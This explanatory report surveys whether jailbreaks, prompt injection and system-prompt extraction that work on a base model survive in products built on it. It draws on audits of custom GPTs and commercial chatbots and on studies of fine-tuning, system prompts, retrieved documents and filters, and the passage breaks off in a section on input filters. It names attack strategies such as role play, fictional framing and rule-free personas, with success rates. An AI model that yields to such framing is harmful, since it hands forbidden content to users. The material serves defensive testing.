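# Testing whether a released AI product still has the exploits of its base model

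## What does a product take over from its base model, and what does its developer add?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of those two models took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Few companies can pay for that much computing, so most AI products start from a model that another organisation has trained, called the product's base model. The product is the service that people reach through a website, an app or a phone line, and it consists of the base model plus everything its developer has put around it.

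Researchers often use "base model" to mean a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. In the wider sense that matters for products, it means whatever model the developer starts from, which has usually had safety training already. Several other developers may also have modified it. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the descent of 109,211 models through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It found that 98,436 of them (90.1%) descend from just 161 root models. Of the models that served as a base for others, 42.8% were themselves fine-tuned from earlier models. These figures count models, not finished products, but they suggest that many developers depend on the same few starting points.

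An exploit is a repeatable way of getting a model or product to do what its rules forbid. People find exploits in base models and share them. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, distinguish two kinds that need only text. In a jailbreak, the user's messages get the model to give a forbidden answer. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will later process for another user. A developer who reads that the base model has such an exploit needs to find out whether it still works in the product.

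### Calling a model or downloading it

What a developer can find out about a base model's exploits, and do about them, depends first on where the model runs. A model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Some makers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface (API), which takes text from the developer's software and returns text. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini work this way. Other makers publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta does with Llama 4 and Alibaba with Qwen 3. OpenAI does both, and the smaller of its published gpt-oss models runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

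With a hosted model, the developer can observe only behaviour. Zingg and colleagues list the available checks: sending prompts and studying the replies, comparing patterns of replies to detect whether the host has swapped the model, and rerunning published benchmarks. The developer has to trust the host on everything else, including whether a future update will change how the model behaves. A developer who has the weights can also use a checksum to confirm that the file is the one the maker published, and can examine the model's internal workings while it runs. This access helps less with finding exploits, because there is no clear link between the weights and the model's behaviour. Nobody can find a flaw by reading the weights, as a programmer might by reading code, so both kinds of developer have to test.

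Open and hosted models differ much more in what a developer can change. Developers can train downloaded weights further in any way they like. They can't do this with a hosted model, although Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that some hosts let customers fine-tune it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that most closed models offered through an API include some protection, such as filters on input and output, while developers who use open models have to assemble their own. OpenAI likewise warns that some developers using gpt-oss will need extra safeguards to match the protections its hosted models already have. A team that moves from a hosted model to a downloaded one can therefore lose filters it was unaware of.

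A downloaded model repository may also include scripts that run when the model loads, a tokenizer that cuts text into the pieces the model processes, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without altering the base weights. A developer who checks only the main weights file would miss such an adapter.

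Then there is the question of what stays still. Downloaded weights stay as they are until the developer replaces them, and nobody can take them back. This also cuts the developer off from help, since OpenAI can neither add mitigations to a copy of gpt-oss on somebody else's machine nor revoke access to it. (A mitigation is any measure meant to stop an exploit or limit its harm.)

The hosted model behind a product can be updated or shut down. Some names always point to a recent version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 24 November 2026, plans to keep doing so regularly, and recommends its GPT-6.2 family for production use instead. Dated versions are more stable, but they expire. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer whose live product ran on gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 cited the company's notice that this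 version would shut down on 10 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. The developer could not tell from the notice whether the undated name would keep working. Warning periods are short. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives users of several older image models six months, and an email reproduced in another forum post, *Deprecation notice*, gives three to six months for a batch of older models. After a shutdown, the product has to run on a different model, and its developer has to recheck anything they had learned about an exploit on the old one.

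### One message on its way through a product

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain offers its customers an assistant on its website, in its phone app and on a voice line. The assistant answers questions about opening hours, stock and orders, and explains in plain words what the leaflet in a medicine box says. It runs on a dated version of a hosted model. Under the chain's one firm rule, the assistant may repeat the dose on the leaflet but must refer any question about taking more, or about a person whom the leaflet excludes, to a pharmacist. The base model in this example has a known exploit in which framing a request a certain way gets it to recommend doses above the leaflet's maximum. The chain has read about this and wants to know whether its own assistant will do the same.

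Suppose a customer asks in the app whether she can take another painkiller, because the last one didn't work. Before the base model receives her message, an input filter, which is a separate program or model, checks it for forbidden or suspicious content. There may be two such filters, one on the chain's servers and one at the host. The chain's software also adds the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every conversation, which include the rule about doses. It then searches the chain's leaflets and adds the passages on that painkiller.

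All of this reaches the base model as one long text. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no built-in division between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from the rule, the leaflet and the customer's question alike. Makers train models to give some parts more weight than others. In gpt-oss, system messages get the most weight, followed by developer messages, user messages, the model's own earlier messages and, last, the results of tools. But this order is a trained tendency rather than an enforced rule, so an exploit can get round it.

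If the model needs the customer's order record, it produces a tool call, which is text in a fixed format requesting that record. If the chain's software approves the request, it carries it out and sends the record back to the model as more text. This can happen several times before the model produces an answer. Output filters then check the answer (again, perhaps one at the host and one at the chain), and the app displays it.

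| Step | Who controls it with a hosted model | Who controls it with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The host runs one; the chain can add its own | The chain, if it installs one |
| System prompt | The chain | The chain |
| Retrieved documents | The chain selects them; drug makers write them | The same |
| Base model | The host | The chain, which can retrain its copy |
| Tool calls | The model produces the request; the chain's software allows or refuses it | The same |
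| Output filter | The host runs one; the chain can add its own | The chain, if it installs one |

This split broadly follows Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, which assigns the model and any built-in filtering to the platform, and the configuration, data sources and plugins to the application. The division can vary a little because a provider may let customers adjust some of its controls, as Microsoft notes in its guidance for its Azure cloud service. Hosts have also begun to sell more of the surrounding layers. In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations that pair a model with software for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources. A real pharmacy might well buy one, but the invented chain uses the ordinary model and builds the rest itself.

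The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)'s *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) tries to connect blame with control. It works through a case close to the pharmacy's: a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model's provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform for keeping its customers' systems apart. The application's developer is responsible for the guardrails and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deploys the chatbot must have classified the data and planned for incidents. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, although its own table marks retrieved documents on a managed platform as "shared". Still, the main allocation seems right for the pharmacy chain,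 which did not create the base model's weakness and cannot repair it, but does choose the safeguards between that weakness and its customers.

### Why a patch often leaves the weakness in place

In ordinary software, a patch usually replaces the faulty code. Zingg and colleagues write that most security patches change only a few lines and that app stores and automatic updaters deliver them. David C gives the example of SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can now eliminate the flaw by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

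No one has an equivalent for language models. A maker can fine-tune the model on examples of the exploit or try to make it "unlearn" the behaviour, but Zingg and colleagues judge both methods unreliable and say they sometimes hide a vulnerability better instead of removing it. In their view, only retraining from scratch gives certainty that a particular vulnerability is gone, and few makers will pay for that each time somebody reports a new one. Even a retrained model produces new text by design, so it may produce something unsafe that nobody has seen before. David C similarly expects that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact. The argument about retraining also applies to a jailbreak like the dosage exploit, where the customer simply asks for something the model should refuse. David C's argument does not directly apply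 there, because it depends on the mixing of instructions and data.

When the pharmacy chain patches its assistant, it will probably add a sentence to the system prompt and a rule to the output filter. These may help, but they don't change the host's copy of the model, which will still produce the same dose recommendations for anyone who reaches it without that prompt and filter.

### Four states of an inherited exploit

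Because a product has so many parts, "fixed" and "not fixed" are too coarse. An exploit that works against the base model can be in any of four states in the product:

- Removed from the model. The model inside the product no longer produces the forbidden output, even with every other layer switched off.
- Blocked by another layer. The model would still produce it, but a filter, the system prompt or a limit on tools prevents the forbidden result.
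- Harmless in this product. The exploit works and nothing stops it, but the product lacks the tool or the data that would turn it into damage.
- Still open. The forbidden result reaches the user, or the forbidden action takes place.

Whether an exploit is harmful can depend on the product's tools. David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker whatever direct access to those tools would give. An exploit that makes a model alter prescriptions is therefore harmless in an assistant that cannot alter them, but becomes dangerous once somebody adds that feature. By contrast, the dosage exploit would produce equally unsafe advice even if the pharmacy chain removed every tool and document from its assistant, because the base model learned figures about medicines in training and the harm lies in the reply itself.

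An exploit removed from the model is easy to confuse with one blocked by another layer, because the customer sees a refusal either way. A developer who has downloaded the weights can check by switching off the filters and sending the request to the model alone. The pharmacy can take away its own layers, but the host's filters may remain, so a refusal could come from the model or from a filter that the host might later change. A block holds only where the blocking layer runs. If the chain installed its output filter on the website and in the app but not on the voice line, the exploit is blocked at two entry points (ways to reach the product) and may be open at the third. When the chain first reads about the dosage exploit, it knows only that the base model has it.

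## Do the base model's weaknesses survive in products built on it?

Researchers who audited finished products found that most of the products broke rules set by the host or the developer, and that the base models often broke the same rules. Much of this evidence comes from custom GPTs, chatbots that people configure on top of an OpenAI model and publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. The creator writes a system prompt and can also upload documents, switch on tools such as web search, and connect the chatbot to outside services. None of this changes the model's weights or adds a filter. A custom GPT is therefore much simpler than the pharmacy's assistant, and it shows what happens to a base model's weaknesses when a developer adds little besides instructions.

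### Direct questions to 782 chatbots

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, set out to measure how many custom GPTs break the rules of OpenAI's GPT store. They chose three rules, which forbid GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, violations of other people's privacy, and academic dishonesty. For each rule they searched the store with five keywords, such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and collected 821 GPTs in all. After they dropped those with no description and those on which the software failed, 782 remained.

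GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote questions for each GPT based on its title and description. The team's software then typed five of these questions into the GPT through the ChatGPT website. All five were direct requests for something the rule forbids, with no story or role to disguise them. The team also prepared disguised questions but left them out, partly because three human annotators could hardly agree on which answers to them broke the rules. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the annotators' agreement was 0.83 for direct questions and 0.13 for disguised ones.

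GPT-4o also judged whether each answer broke the rule. OpenAI's rules are only a sentence or so long, so the researchers wrote fuller versions with explicit criteria. One rule-breaking answer out of five was enough to mark a GPT as non-compliant. To check the judge, one annotator labelled 40 answers without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 39 (97.5%). That is a good result, but with so few answers, the judge's true error rate could easily be several times higher than 2.5%. Writing the questions and judging the answers cost only $10.06 for all 782 GPTs.

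Of the 782 GPTs, 459 (58.7%) broke a rule at least once. The rate was 98.0% among romantic GPTs, about two thirds among academic ones and 7.4% among cybersecurity ones. Because these rates differ so much, the overall figure depends heavily on how many GPTs of each kind the keywords matched, and it is not an estimate for the whole store.

### The same questions put to ChatGPT

To find out where the violations came from, Rodriguez and colleagues put the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT, running first GPT-4 and then GPT-4o. This worked for 688 of the 782 sets of questions. With GPT-4, the results were:

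| | ChatGPT broke the rule | ChatGPT kept the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT broke the rule | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT kept the rule | 14 | 292 |

ChatGPT and the custom GPTs agreed on 640 sets, or 93%. A more useful number for a developer is the persistence rate, which is the share of cases succeeding against the base model that also succeed against the product. ChatGPT broke the rule on 362 sets, and the custom GPTs broke it on 348 of those, a persistence rate of 96%. The run with GPT-4o gives almost the same figure. ChatGPT kept the rule on 326 sets, and the custom GPTs broke it on 34 of those, or about 10%.

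Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that most violations originate in the base model and that customisation tends to amplify them. One widely used GPT, advertised for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay when asked. Its creator probably never intended this, but the base model could do it and nothing prevented it. They also found violations that customisation had added. Several romantic GPTs took on the persona of a partner or posted links to outside services advertising similar chatbots, while ChatGPT did neither when asked comparable questions.

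The 96% persistence rate mostly measures something milder than surviving exploits. The questions contained no jailbreak, and in many cases the base model's ordinary willingness to help was what persisted. When ChatGPT writes an essay on request, for example, it breaks only the rule on academic dishonesty. The rule on romance covers GPTs "dedicated to" companionship, which ChatGPT is not. This willingness still matters to developers, who have to supply the whole restriction wherever a product forbids what its base model does freely. The pharmacy chain is in this position, because its rule about sending customers to a pharmacist is stricter than anything the base model's maker is likely to have trained into it.

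The unit of comparison also makes the match look a little closer than it is. Each case is a set of five questions, and the whole set counts as a failure if any answer is bad. If a custom GPT failed on the second question and ChatGPT on the fourth, the table would still show them as agreeing. A question-by-question comparison could give a lower persistence rate.

### Seven hostile prompts and a larger sample

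Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe by Design?*, tested custom GPTs with prompts meant to bypass their safeguards or use them for crime. OpenAI's limits allowed their two accounts only 100 prompts every three hours, so they drew a random 5% sample from a list of 349,000 GPTs, of which 14,904 were still available. They tested each GPT for seven threats, using one fixed prompt per threat, and recorded every reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. They do not explain who or what judged the replies.

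In a preprint of the same study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), the category counts add up to about 4,650 GPTs rather than 14,904. The gap seems to arise because the team used only 200 GPTs from each of two large categories. Half of each 200 were the most popular GPTs in their category, so the final sample was no longer purely random.

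The researchers also sent the seven prompts to eight uncustomised OpenAI models and recorded a single yes or no for each. The GPT-4 results are worth listing separately because, when the researchers asked some custom GPTs which model they ran on, the answers included only GPT-4 and one other model.

| Threat | Custom GPTs that failed | Uncustomised GPT-4 | Uncustomised models that failed, out of eight |
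|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character who gives forbidden information | 96.51% | Failed | 4 |
| Revealing the system prompt | 92.90% | Resisted | 0 |
| Writing a phishing email | 91.22% | Resisted | 0 |
| Writing a message that tricks someone into a fake login | 80.08% | Resisted | 0 |
| Writing malicious code | 69.47% | Failed | 2 |
| Reverse psychology | 51.38% | Resisted | 4 |
| Adopting a persona that has no rules | 5.98% | Failed | 1 |

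Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude from this that over 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection, and that customised products often inherit or amplify the base models' weaknesses. They give no cut-off for "adequate". In their counts for the seven named categories of GPT, 99.5% failed at least one test and 98.2% failed at least two.

"Inherited" fits the role-playing exploit well, since half the uncustomised models and nearly every custom GPT fell for it. The evidence for "amplified" comes mainly from threats such as phishing, where all eight uncustomised models refused and 91% of the custom GPTs complied. One attempt per model is very little evidence about any single model. But if the uncustomised models were as compliant as the custom GPTs, all eight would be extraordinarily unlikely to refuse, so something must have differed between the two groups.

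Customisation may not be the cause. The other model that custom GPTs named, GPT-4-turbo, was not among the eight, and 81 of the 114 GPTs that failed every test said they ran on it. Those statements are weak evidence too, because a chatbot may be wrong about its own model. The comparison for system prompts has another problem, because a model without a developer's instructions has none to reveal, so its success on that test doesn't show the effect of adding them. The persona exploit worked on GPT-4, but 94% of the custom GPTs resisted it, which a general claim that customisation makes weaknesses worse doesn't explain.

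### Why 58.7% and "over 95%" measure different things

The two headline figures count different failures in different populations, so they aren't rival estimates of how many custom GPTs are unsafe. Rodriguez and colleagues selected GPTs by topic and directly asked each one to break a rule related to its subject. Ogundoyin and colleagues sampled GPTs from across the store and sent them all the same seven attacks, whatever their purpose. A cooking assistant that would write a phishing email counts as a failure in the second study but would not have been included in the first.

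Results on computer crime depend heavily on how a request is worded. Under direct questioning, only 7.4% of the cybersecurity GPTs broke the privacy rule, which in the researchers' expanded version covers phishing and covert surveillance. Ogundoyin and colleagues report that 69% of the GPTs in their study wrote malicious code, but only when the request came inside a fictional scene. The GPTs refused direct requests for the code. Rodriguez and colleagues saw something similar in a single GPT, which refused to help build a monitoring tool when the request mentioned that the target had not consented, but helped when the request left that out. A developer who tests only direct requests would therefore get a misleadingly good result.

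The studies broadly suggest that heavy use of a GPT doesn't mean anyone has found and fixed its weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.07 between the number of chats a GPT had received and its compliance. Ogundoyin and colleagues found somewhat more weakness among less popular GPTs, but for some attacks, over 99% of the top-rated ones failed too.

Rodriguez and colleagues say the base model largely determines whether a GPT complies. Ogundoyin and colleagues say resistance depends on the developer's practices, not the base model, because the GPTs that resisted every threat and those that resisted none named the same two models. But only 21 GPTs resisted every threat, 11 of those refused to name their model, and a few may have resisted by chance, since each threat was tried only once. Both claims can be partly true. A developer may be able to build a resistant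 product on a weak model, but few creators of custom GPTs did. The custom GPTs followed the rule on only 14 of the 362 sets of questions on which ChatGPT broke it.

### Seventeen commercial products

Custom GPTs are often made by amateurs, and one might expect a company with a security team to do better. In *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, researchers from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks attacked 17 chatbots and text generators from a published list of the 50 most popular AI websites. They used each product's default model and reported results as of 10 November 2024. They had expected these products to have strong safeguards beyond the base model's training.

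The team tested eight goals by hand, such as obtaining malicious code, instructions for crime or the product's system prompt. For each goal, they used six single-message strategies and two that build up over a conversation. Each strategy had five prompts, and they sent each prompt five times. This makes 1,600 attempts per product, compared with five in the study by Rodriguez and colleagues and seven in the one by Ogundoyin and colleagues.

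At least one attack worked on each of the 17 products. For goals involving harmful content, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result) was 20.7% to 28.3% with single messages and 39.5% to 54.6% with conversations. Unit 42 cautions that this comparison favours conversations, because the team chose the two strongest conversational strategies but a broad mix of single-message ones. Some single-message strategies succeeded more often than either conversational strategy. Requests placed inside a story succeeded 52% to 74% of the time, depending on the goal.

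These figures are shares of attempts, whereas those for custom GPTs are shares of products that failed. A product that fails on one attempt in four will almost certainly count as a failure after a few dozen attempts. The finding that all 17 products failed is therefore much less surprising than it sounds, and it doesn't show that they were weaker than custom GPTs. They were plainly stronger against some attack goals. More than nine in ten custom GPTs revealed their system prompt in response to one fixed request, while the best strategy against the commercial products obtained it in 9.9% of attempts. Attempts to extract personal data from the commercial products always failed.

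The commercial products also resisted the well-known trick of asking a chatbot to adopt a persona without rules. It worked in fewer than one attempt in ten, close to the result for custom GPTs. Unit 42 thinks makers have trained newer models against known attacks like this one. If that is right, a product can inherit fixes as well as weaknesses from its base model, without any work by its developers.

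Unit 42 did not run the same attacks on the base models, so its results show that many exploits still worked on the products, but not how many the products' own safeguards stopped. The article doesn't name the products, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on them, and Palo Alto Networks sells defences against this kind of attack. These are reasons to want an independent repeat, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

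None of these audits separates out products whose developers fine-tuned the model, and fine-tuning can itself damage safety training. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that exploits discovered on a released model carry over best to the models fine-tuned from it.

### What a comparison with the base model can show about cause

When an exploit works against both the base model and the product, the developer knows that the product's added layers did not stop it, but not that the base model caused the product's failure. The base model often will be the cause, as with the document tool that wrote an essay. But a custom GPT whose system prompt tells it to act as the user's girlfriend would probably break the rule on romance even if its base model declined such requests by default. Because ChatGPT also broke the rule in these tests, the custom GPT's failure is counted among the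 348 shared failures and looks inherited. The comparison shows that the model could fail without the customisation, but it can't show that a better model would have made the product safe.

A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so some of the 48 disagreements between the custom GPTs and GPT-4 must be due to chance. Rodriguez and colleagues do not report how often a chatbot's result changed when they asked again. If all the disagreements were due to chance, they should split about evenly, but only the custom GPT broke the rules in 34 cases and only ChatGPT in 14. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. Something about the custom GPTs probably did make them slightly more prone to break the rules, although the counts don't identify which part of the configuration was responsible.

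Hidden filters are a harder problem because repeating the test doesn't help. Suppose the pharmacy's host filters medical advice without telling its customers. If the filter covers every request, the dosage exploit will fail against both the base model and the assistant, and the chain may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have the weakness. If the filter covers only requests that arrive without a developer's system prompt, the exploit will fail against the base model but work in the assistant. The chain would then blame its own instructions for a weakness in the base model. If the filter covers only the assistant, the chain will wrongly credit its own patch with blocking the exploit.

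Both comparisons for custom GPTs are open to the same doubt, because ChatGPT is itself a finished product with instructions and safeguards that OpenAI controls. Ogundoyin and colleagues describe their comparison as a test of the "moderation systems" of OpenAI's models, which doesn't separate what a model refuses from what a filter blocks. The 292 sets of questions on which both ChatGPT and the custom GPT followed the rules may include some that GPT-4 alone would have answered. The 34 violations that appeared only in custom GPTs may include some that a safeguard in ChatGPT blocked. In these studies, "inherited" is best read as "already present in ChatGPT".

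A developer with downloaded weights can avoid most of this by testing the model alone. With a hosted model, the comparison can show whether the developer's own additions stop an exploit, but only the host can tell whether a remaining weakness comes from the model or from a gap in the host's filters. Microsoft warns that weaknesses found in a base model may not appear in the product built on it.

### Newer models

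The custom GPTs in these audits ran on models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the commercial products ran on whichever model was the default in late 2024. OpenAI and its competitors have released several generations of models since then. Nobody appears to have published results from repeating any of the three audits on products that run on 2026 models, so there is no current figure for how many products keep their base model's weaknesses.

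*BMMS* (2026) reports how often models break published rules when test prompts put them under pressure. OpenAI's Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, marks some rules as hard constraints. GPT-4o failed 41.5% of the tests on those rules, and an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 failed 31.7%. Two of Anthropic's Claude models, for which OpenAI did not write the rules, failed 22.0% and 23.2%. GPT-5.5 did clearly better than GPT-4o, but a developer who builds on it still starts with a model that breaks OpenAI's hard constraints in almost a third of such tests.

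## How do fine-tuning, system prompts, retrieved documents and filters change the weakness?

Each layer a developer adds to a model with known exploits can make an exploit harder to use, make it easier or have no effect on it. Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so only it can remove a weakness from the model or add a new one.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Suppose the pharmacy chain moves its assistant to downloaded weights and fine-tunes them on a few thousand past conversations to match the chain's tone. Even if nothing in those conversations is harmful, the fine-tuned model may answer requests that it used to refuse.

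Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat from its published weights. To measure the change in safety, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the makers' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. Few product developers would do that, but safety also declined, though by less, after training on ordinary public datasets of helpful questions and answers.

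Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes. New training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Or a large set of examples that show only helping may upset the balance that safety training strikes between helping people and avoiding harm. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation in *Safety Offset Learning*. They say refusals weaken when fine-tuning teaches a model to answer what it used to refuse. Ordinary harmless data did only modest damage in their tests.

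Other researchers have found much larger effects. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies in which training on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. In at least one of those studies, the researchers deliberately picked examples that resemble harmful ones, so a typical company's data may do less damage. Because the examples are harmless, a program that screens training data for harmful content will find nothing to remove, and the developer can discover the loss only by testing the model after training.

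That test has to check how the model responds to a request. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning of speech-processing models suppressed their refusals but preserved their ability to detect harm. If text models behave the same way, the chain can't check its fine-tuned model by asking it which requests are dangerous, because the model might label the dosage exploit as dangerous and still answer it.

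Training can also make a model safer. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes a cybersecurity assistant that Cisco built on the base model of Llama 3.1-8B and trained to follow instructions. It refused or safely answered 92% of 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test set, and did clearly better than Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1-8B.

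Cisco did no dedicated safety training beyond the basics, and some of the 92% may come from a built-in system prompt that improved safety in its internal tests. The starting model had no trained refusals, so the result shows that a developer can add refusals. It doesn't show whether a developer can restore refusals that earlier fine-tuning damaged. Cisco also didn't train the model to resist jailbreaks. Zingg and colleagues warn that such training may hide a weakness without removing it, and their warning still applies to a known exploit.

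### Rules in the system prompt

Most developers write their rules into the system prompt rather than changing the model's weights. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled test of this approach in *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*. They used GPT-4.1 to write 300 company policies for 30 industries and kept 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone. A typical prohibition forbids a learning platform's assistant from editing students' essays, which most models do readily.

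For the single-request test, the team paired each policy with five permitted questions and changed each question just enough to make it forbidden. They gave the forbidden versions to six models, with and without the policy in the system prompt. GPT-4.1 rated every answer from 1 (full compliance with the policy) to 5 (a clear violation), and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as "borderline or worse". The share of GPT-4o's answers rated 4 or 5 fell from 37.6% without the policy to 1.2% with it.

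The researchers then tested each prohibition with a stronger automated attack. One model planned five strategies, and another carried out each one in a conversation of up to seven turns, adapting to the replies. A prohibition counted as broken if any of the five conversations led to a clear violation.

| Model | Single requests without the policy: borderline or worse | Single requests with the policy: borderline or worse | Single requests with the policy: clear violations | Prohibitions clearly broken by the automated attacker, with the policy |
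|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9% | 7.4% | 1.8% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 12.4% | 3.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.5% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2% | 10.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% |

The last column counts only clear violations, so GPT-4o's 25.1% should be compared with 0.2%, not 1.2%. The two percentages also have different denominators, since 0.2% is a share of answers and 25.1% is the share of prohibitions broken in at least one of five attack conversations. Even if each of those prohibitions was broken in only one conversation, about 5% of the conversations succeeded, which is about 25 times the rate for single requests.

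The difference came from an attacker who adapted, most effectively through role play and invented stories, and not from the length of the conversation alone. When the team simply asked two to four permitted questions and then a forbidden one, five of the six models broke their rules no more often than on single requests. Results on single requests were also a poor guide to which model would best resist the attacker. Qwen3 32B committed fewer clear violations than Llama 3.3 70B on single requests, but the attacker got it to break almost twice as many prohibitions.

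The attack figures may be somewhat too high. Two people checked 26 of the conversations with GPT-4o and agreed with each other much more than with the automated judge (0.73 against 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). They dismissed some "violations" because the answer contained only generic or fictional information, or because the attack no longer targeted the rule. The team also didn't measure how often the policies made the models refuse or block legitimate requests (over-refusal).

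Going by the single-request results, a customer of the pharmacy chain who plainly asks for a forbidden dose is much less likely to get one if the system prompt forbids it. But the forbidden questions in that test contained no exploits, and the chain's problem is customers who use them. Under attack, GPT-4o did worst on the policies for three industries, one of which was alternative medicine.

The host's filters may not help with such rules either. When Varshney and colleagues ran a standard content filter over the answers that the models gave without a policy, it flagged at most 0.4% of them. The filter checked for violence, abuse and similar harms, which do not include editing an essay. It might also miss a recommendation to take two more tablets.

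### Documents that accompany the question

The chain adds passages from its leaflets to each question, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether models are safer when their answers can follow a supplied text. They asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions with and without documents. For the version with documents, they used a search program to pick the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia and told the models to use only those. They used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to assess the answers.

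Eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe answers when they were given retrieved documents. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Only 5.3% of the document sets contained a harmful answer to the question. Even when every document was safe, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, and these made up 81.8% of all its unsafe answers. GPT-4o's rate was 11.4% with safe documents and 3.6% with none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate hardly changed (0.3% to 0.7%).

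The researchers read a sample of these cases and saw two patterns. Sometimes a model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles into advice on avoiding the police. In other cases it ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details from its own training. An and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly covers questions asked without documents, so it doesn't trigger a refusal when the request is to summarise sources. They also suspect that once the model starts to answer, it draws on everything it learned in training.

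Their comparison changed both the instructions and the documents, so it is somewhat unclear which was responsible. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes more carefully. They wrote harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and put them to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lack the answer, and with random safe documents. An answer counted as unsafe only if two of three automated judges agreed that it was.

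All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the answer, and the fewest when the documents were random. So long input by itself doesn't seem to weaken refusals, although a model told to rely on irrelevant documents may decline only because they contain nothing it can use. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models gave about as many unsafe answers as they did without documents, or fewer. Phi-4 gave slightly more, and Qwen-2.5-7B gave more. These results weaken the general claim that safe documents make models unsafe, but the effect could still be large for particular models.

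The dosage exploit probably falls under this uncertain condition. A leaflet names the medicine and its maximum dose but doesn't recommend exceeding it, so the harmful part of the answer would have to come from the model. The chain has to test this itself, with retrieval of its own leaflets switched on, because Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test set doesn't include medical advice and the effect varies from model to model.

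Retrieved documents can also stop an exploit by accident. An and colleagues found that machine-optimised prompts that broke a model on its own failed once retrieved documents were added to the input. If something similar happened in the pharmacy's assistant, the exploit would appear to be gone although nobody had fixed it, and it might return when the chain changed its search settings or replaced a leaflet.

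A model can also appear safe because it is less capable. Gemma-7B gave few unsafe answers with documents, but it also declined 22.2% of a set of harmless questions, while no other model declined more than 4.7%. The researchers concluded that it was bad at extracting answers from documents. A more capable successor might well lose that protection.

### Filters before and after the model

Filters often produce the most striking improvements, but their drawbacks are also easy to see. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev, a decision model that returns a probability instead of text, to filter prompts before they reached Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. Jev estimated how likely each prompt was to be harmful. The test used 720 prompts labeled harmful in two public collections and 250 safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words.

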